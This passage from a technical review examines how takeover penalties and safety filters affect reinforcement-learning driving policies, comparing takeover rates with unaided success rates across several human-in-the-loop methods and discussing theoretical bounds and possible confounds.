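Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\alpha$ and compared its effect with that of penalties for actual safety violations. In a flight with a real drone, a policy trained with the filter and $\alpha=1$ followed its path more smoothly and accurately than one trained without the filter or any safety penalty. The policies differed in both filter and penalty, so the flight does not isolate the penalty's effect. The filter also stayed on during the flight. The researchers acknowledge that a policy trained this way may depend on its filter, but consider this acceptable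 because they never intend to remove it. The best weight for their purpose may therefore be too small for a policy that has to drive unaided.

The effect of a weight of 1 also depends on the form of the penalty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the plain distance between the two actions, with no separate weight. A correction of 0.1 therefore gives a penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.01 under the squared version at $\alpha=1$. A correction of 2 gives a penalty of 2, compared with 4 under the squared version. Because the squared penalty is smaller for small corrections and larger for large ones, a weight that suits one form may not suit the other.

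*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) uses three penalties with separate weights. The first depends on the size of the correction, the second on how far the original command broke the safety conditions, and the third on how far the filter had to relax those conditions because it could not satisfy them all. The correction penalty has the form

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1 ,$$

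where $\Delta$ is a weighted measure of the correction and $\sigma$ sets the scale. This is 0 without a correction and never falls below −1, so even an extreme correction can't swamp the rest of the reward. The drawback is that very bad and extremely bad proposals cost almost the same.

### Slow and over-cautious driving

A large penalty can make the policy give up useful manoeuvres. Suppose overtaking earns 3 points more than following, but has a 5% chance of making the guardian take over for 10 steps. With a cost $c$ per takeover step, the expected penalty is $0.5c$. Overtaking is better by 2.5 points at $c=1$ and breaks even at $c=6$. At $c=206$, the value the multiplier reached in the controller's worked example, overtaking is worse by 100 points. If the takeovers were unnecessary, the policy has learned to avoid a safe manoeuvre.

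The usual scores can fail to show that a car drives too slowly. Under MetaDrive's reward, a slow car earns less per step but takes more steps, so its total on arrival is about the same as a fast car's. Success rate and collision counts do not measure speed either, unless the car is so slow that it runs out of time. Researchers therefore need to report speed or journey time separately.

Slow driving can also come from copying a cautious guardian, which is how Li and colleagues explain why their policies drive slowly. The effects of the penalty and the imitation are hard to separate in their method, because the cosine cost is highest when the policy accelerates while the person brakes. Without the cost, the policy would still learn to imitate the person, since the ranking term raises the value of braking in those situations. Their version without the cost drove off the road, so its speed would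 be weak evidence about what caused the slow driving.

A policy can also drive slowly without a takeover penalty. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, behavior cloning, which had no penalty, drove at little more than half the speed of the expert-guided policy, which had one. The methods differ in too many ways to show that the penalty made the car faster, but it did not force the car to drive very slowly.

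One way to separate the two causes is to train policies on the same human driving with several penalty weights and measure their speed in unaided tests. If the policies drove more slowly at higher weights, the penalty would be at least partly responsible. If they were equally slow at every weight that produced a competent driver, imitation or the guardian's limits on exploration would be more likely causes.

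A policy can be more cautious without being much slower. Hu and colleagues' policy, which is penalized for predicted danger, had far fewer collisions than soft actor-critic and was only slightly slower. However, this result comes from one weight-adjustment scheme on one set of dangerous scenes, and the penalty was for predicted danger rather than takeovers.

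## Whether the penalties reduce reliance on the guardian

A takeover penalty is meant to produce a policy that drives as well alone as it does with its guardian. Most driving experiments measure this only indirectly, by reporting how often the guardian took over during training and how well the policy drove in unaided tests on other roads.

### Takeovers during training

In the expert-guided experiments of Peng and colleagues, the expert took over often at first and less often once the policy had learned the basics. The expert was a fixed network, so the drop must have come from changes in how the policy drove, not from the fatigue or growing trust that could affect a human guardian. With the expert's help, the car reached its destination about as often as the expert did from the start of training. In unaided tests on unfamiliar roads, its success rate rose over training to 0.85, nearly matching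 the expert's 0.86.

Takeovers also became rarer in the human copilot experiments. Li and colleagues report that the person drove for 28% of all training steps, and that this share fell over the 50 minutes. The cosine cost per episode fell as well, so the policy's actions probably moved closer to the person's.

Averaging the takeover rate over all of training hides how it changes. A policy whose takeover rate falls steadily from 60% to zero has the same 30% average as one whose rate stays at 30%, but only the first ends up driving alone.

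Xue and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the expert-guided method when they compared it with TS2C. In their experiments, the expert-guided method's takeover rate stayed high, while TS2C's dropped quickly as soon as the learner began to drive. They attribute the expert-guided method's high rate to its action-based switch.

The two accounts may be compatible, because Peng and colleagues counted takeover steps per episode, while Xue and colleagues measured takeover steps as a share of all steps. At the expert-guided policy's average speed, a complete drive takes roughly 240 steps, so a policy that used its full budget of 20 takeover steps would have a takeover rate of about 8%. That rate could be much lower than at the start of training and still seem high compared with that of TS2C, whose thresholds Xue and colleagues set to keep the rate below 5%.

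Both levels therefore depend partly on settings. Raising TS2C's thresholds immediately lowers the takeover rate without any change in the policy. The rate also depends on the driving environment. In the real-vehicle training of Li and colleagues, takeovers rose when the researchers introduced pedestrians and other traffic.

### Takeover rates and unaided success

In Peng and colleagues' proxy value propagation experiments, people used a keyboard to supervise four methods in MetaDrive. Two of the four penalize takeovers in some form.

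| Method | Penalty | Takeover rate | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | none | 0.76 | 0.045 |
| Intervention weighted regression | none | 0.79 | 0.465 |
| Human copilot method | cosine cost and ranking term | 0.48 | 0.139 |
| Proxy value propagation | label of −1 | 0.37 | 0.857 |

Both penalized methods look better than both unpenalized ones when compared by takeover rate. However, the copilot method did much worse than intervention weighted regression in unaided tests.

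Even the difference in takeover rates may not be real. In the original copilot experiments, Li and colleagues first trained HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression on 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, then added supervised rounds of 5,000 steps. The totals behind the table, 51,000 steps for HG-DAgger and 45,000 for intervention weighted regression, fit the same procedure. If these totals include the recordings, people drove only about 43% of the supervised steps for HG-DAgger and 39% for intervention weighted regression. Both rates would be lower than the penalized copilot method's 48%, reversing its apparent advantage. This is an inference from the totals, since Peng and colleagues don't describe starting with recorded driving.

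Of the four methods in the same researchers' CARLA runs, the copilot method needed the least human driving (4,800 steps, against 6,600 for proxy value propagation) but had the lowest success rate. Human driving is also training data, so a policy trained with more takeovers may drive better because it had more to learn from.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* provides another comparison, with human supervisors and only 10,000 steps per method, which is too few to include 30,000 recorded steps.

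| Method | Takeover rate | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Proxy value propagation | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Human copilot method | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Here the methods with fewer takeovers generally drove better alone, but methods with a penalty did not consistently do better than those without one. Thrifty-DAgger, an imitation method in which the program requests help when its estimated confidence is low, matched the unaided success rate of proxy value propagation with about a third less human driving. The copilot method, which has a penalty, had more takeovers and a lower success rate than intervention weighted regression.

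### The conflicting copilot results

In its original experiments, the copilot method had an unaided success rate of 0.83, against 0.64 for intervention weighted regression. Intervention weighted regression had the higher rate in both later comparisons. The results therefore conflict on whether the copilot penalty produces more independent drivers.

The control device explains part of the conflict. Li and colleagues used a steering wheel, while the 0.139 comes from a keyboard. Peng and colleagues also tried other devices:

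| Device | Copilot takeover rate | Copilot success rate | Proxy value takeover rate | Proxy value success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.53 | 0.355 | 0.26 | 0.808 |
| Keyboard | 0.48 | 0.139 | 0.37 | 0.857 |
| Gamepad | 0.71 | 0.000 | 0.19 | 0.920 |

Even with a wheel, the copilot method's success rate was less than half the original figure, and the person drove almost twice as large a share of the steps. Training length can't explain the worse results, since the new runs lasted 40,000 steps instead of 30,000. The scoring can't explain them either, because Peng and colleagues reported results for the best saved version of each policy, which should have raised the success rate.

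Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap of 0.475, judging by the original runs, whose success rates had a standard deviation of 0.04. But there were only three original runs, and the later figures have no error ranges and probably come from single runs. The three runs also had similar supervision, so they are weak evidence of what happens with a different supervisor. Rare, long takeovers had already cut the original success rate to 0.397, close to the later wheel result.

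The two groups also used different software and settings. Peng and colleagues tripled the learning rate, cut the batch from 1,024 steps to 128 and reduced a setting called the "CQL loss temperature" from 10 to 1. In the expert-guided method, the setting with that name is the weight of the ranking term. If it has the same role here, the later experiments would have tested a takeover penalty ten times as heavy relative to the ranking term. That term raises the value of the human's action by half its weight, which would be 5 points in the original and 0.5 in the later version, while the cosine cost can reach 2 in both.

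No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, so their effect is unknown. However, Peng and colleagues found that on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay near zero, the copilot policy's steering drifted and became less stable as training continued, so people had to intervene often. They attribute such problems to the method's unbounded Q-values.

*HAIM-DRL* also reports 0.83 for the copilot method, though it may not be independent evidence.

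Intervention weighted regression varies almost as much. Its success rate was 0.64 in the original copilot paper, 0.465 in the keyboard comparison, 0.23 after the short 10,000-step run, and 0.70 with a steering wheel in Li and colleagues' work on value distributions. Proxy value propagation outperformed it in all three papers that include both, so that ranking is much more trustworthy than any involving the copilot method.

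### What a low takeover rate guarantees

TS2C's theory gives a reason to expect better unaided driving when takeovers are rare. Write $D(s)$ for the difference between the guardian's and the policy's action probabilities in state $s$. It is 0 if they would drive identically and 2 if they would never choose the same action. As before, $\beta$ is the share of takeovers weighted by this difference:

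$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb E[I(s)\,D(s)]}{\mathbb E[D(s)]},$$

where $I(s)=1$ if the guardian drives in that state and the averages cover the states that the mixed policy visits. Xue and colleagues bound the difference in return between guarded and unguarded driving:

$$|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_n)|\le\frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E[D(s)]=\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E[I(s)\,D(s)].$$

The second form follows from the definition of $\beta$ and is easier to interpret. Disagreement counts only during takeovers, so a takeover adds nothing to the bound if the policy would have driven exactly as the guardian did.

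Suppose the guardian drives 5% of the time, and the difference $D$ between the two drivers is 1 during takeovers and about 0.16 elsewhere. The average difference is then 0.2, so the weighted share is $\beta=0.05/0.2=0.25$. This is five times the takeover rate because takeovers happen where the two drivers disagree most.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and at most 1 point of reward per step, the bound for this example is $0.05\times10{,}000=500$ points. The highest possible return is only 100, so the bound is uninformative. If takeovers fell to 0.5% of steps, with the same disagreement during each, the bound would be 50 points, and at 0.1% it would be 10. The related bound on the states the car visits, which lacks one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, is also uninformative at a 5% takeover rate, because it is 4.95 and the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 2. At a takeover rate of 0.5%, it is about 0.5.

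The theorem supports reducing takeovers, but it can't certify a policy trained at the takeover rates in these experiments. It also compares guarded and unguarded driving on the same roads, while the unaided tests used new roads.

A small gap doesn't mean good driving either. To compare the policy with the best possible one, $\pi^*$, Xue and colleagues add the mixed policy's own shortfall:

$$|J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_n)|\le\frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E[D(s)]+|J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_b)|.$$

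If a policy keeps the car parked and the guardian never takes over, the policy is useless but doesn't rely on the guardian. The first term is zero because removing the guardian changes nothing, and the second term is almost the entire return of a good drive.

### Fewer takeovers without better driving

The simplest way for a policy to avoid takeovers is to park, but the switch that triggers takeovers can rule this out. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, the simulated expert takes over if the forecast path includes a crash or leaves the road, or if the car's average speed is too low. It is harder to stop a policy from copying the guardian's faults, such as waiting behind every slow vehicle, when the switch compares the policy's actions with the guardian's.

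A policy can also avoid takeovers when the switch fails to detect danger. One version of the forecast in predictive preference learning assumes that all other traffic stands still. A guardian that relied only on this forecast could miss a collision with a car about to move into the policy's path, and the policy could keep making the same mistake without causing a takeover. The simplification did little harm in the experiment, where the success rate was 0.78 with it and 0.81 with the full simulator's forecast. It might do more harm on roads with faster cross traffic.

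The length of a takeover can be a design choice. The simulated expert in these experiments keeps control for ten steps at a time, so a mistake that needs three steps of help still counts as ten steps. The control device also affects how much people drive. People supervising proxy value propagation drove 37% of the steps with a keyboard and 19% with a gamepad, although the trained policies were about equally good.

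During a session, human supervisors may also come to trust the policy more and let small mistakes pass, or tire and fail to notice them. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to become more tolerant as the policy improves, but neither the copilot nor the proxy value propagation experiments measured whether this happened.

The evidence on tiredness is indirect. Li and colleagues warn that demanding too much of supervisors can exhaust them and lead to late or incorrect feedback, while Peng and colleagues assume that people stay attentive throughout. Both groups kept sessions to about an hour and had participants rest for at least three hours afterwards. These breaks limit the fatigue people bring to their next session, but they don't prevent fatigue from building up during it.

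Fatigue could also distort comparisons between methods. Participants rated the copilot method as the most stressful to supervise. If tired people miss mistakes, the measured takeover rate for a stressful method will be too low. Fatigue would then have lowered the copilot method's takeover rates in the later experiments, so it can't explain why those rates were high.

Driving skill seems to matter less, at least for simple corrections. *Learning from Human Driving* compares experienced and inexperienced supervisors in CARLA. The resulting systems had driving scores of 35.6 and 34.5 out of 100 on long routes. The researchers suggest that most participants could correct the obvious errors in these tasks. The comparison doesn't address attention or trust, because it measured only the trained systems.

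Crashes during training are a partial check, because they should become more frequent if takeovers fell only because the supervisor had stopped noticing mistakes. In a 20,000-step run of predictive preference learning with a human supervisor, takeovers became rarer while the policy's unaided success improved, and the researchers report that the person needed to intervene less to keep the car safe. These results fit an improving policy better than a tiring supervisor. A stricter check would be to bring back an early version of the policy near the end of a session without telling the supervisor. If the supervisor took over from it less often than at the start, that would show that their standards had changed.

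### Learning from takeovers without a penalty

The method in *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) copies human corrections and has no cost for takeovers. It adds a small network to an existing driving system. The network predicts both the human's action and the probability that a person would take over, $P_{\text{to}}$. The car's action is then a blend:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s)=P_{\text{to}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(s)+\big(1-P_{\text{to}}(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(s).$$

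Here $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the learned imitation of the person, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original system. If the predicted probability is 0.8 and the two output steering values of −0.3 and −0.1, the car steers at −0.26. The original system's weaknesses can remain because the imitation compensates for them. Combining the two may therefore reduce the need for a real supervisor without making the original system more independent.

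The researchers tested the addition with LMDrive, a driving system based on a large language model. On long routes, the driving score rose from 27.0 to 35.6, and the average share of the route completed rose from 47% to 55%. The score for obeying traffic rules, where higher is better, fell from 0.724 to 0.650. This score also fell on long routes for the other two systems they tested, although the paper describes a general reduction in violations. On shorter routes, LMDrive improved on all three measures.

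The size of the improvement on long routes is uncertain. The driving score is supposed to be route completion multiplied by the rule score. For the improved system, the published averages multiply to exactly the reported driving score of 35.6, but for LMDrive alone they multiply to 34.0, while the reported score is 27.0. Averaging over individual routes can produce such a difference, so it isn't necessarily an error. But if the researchers calculated the two systems' driving scores differently, most of the gain could disappear.

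Fresh corrections appear to matter. When the researchers trained once on a fixed set of recordings instead of repeatedly collecting new corrections, the driving score fell to 12.7, well below LMDrive alone. Learning from takeovers can therefore help without a penalty, as HG-DAgger's original car experiment also suggested. But the paper gives no takeover rates, so it's unclear whether people had to intervene less as training went on.

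### Separating the penalty from the demonstrations

Every takeover gives the policy a demonstration, and penalized methods also train it to avoid the next takeover. Comparing a penalized method with an unpenalized one can't separate these effects if the algorithms also differ. They differ in all the comparisons above between the copilot method, proxy value propagation, HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression, and TS2C and the expert-guided method differ in their switches.

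The clearest evidence that the penalty has its own effect, separate from that of the demonstrations, comes from an expert-guided policy that Peng and colleagues trained with only the penalty removed. Takeovers became so frequent that the policy received more demonstrations than it had with the penalty, but it still couldn't drive alone. A shortage of demonstrations therefore can't explain the failure. The single copilot run and the TS2C comparison suggest the same conclusion.

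These experiments are good evidence that a penalty can be necessary when the algorithm would otherwise reward the policy for getting into situations the guardian has to rescue it from. They don't show that a penalty would help every method, since imitation methods have no such reward to counteract.

Predictive preference learning allows a different separation, between copying the guardian and learning from the overruled action. With a simulated expert and 10,000 steps of training, the researchers found:

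| Training signal | Takeover rate | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Imitation of the expert only | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of the expert's action in forecast states | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Overruled actions replaced with random ones | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Comparisons with overruled actions, no imitation | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The expert drove almost the same amount in the first two versions, yet the full method succeeded nearly twice as often. Information about what the expert rejected can thus greatly improve unaided driving while barely changing the takeover rate, so comparing these versions by takeovers alone would miss most of the benefit.

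A negative signal isn't enough by itself, because the form of the loss also matters. Two other methods that learn from the same kind of comparison, IPO and SLiC-HF, had success rates of 0.35 and 0.32. A third, DPO, reached 0.80 with the help of a policy pretrained on 10,000 expert steps.

Proxy value propagation lacks an equivalent test. Peng and colleagues did not try removing only the −1 labels, so the method's strong unaided results could come mainly from the +1 labels.
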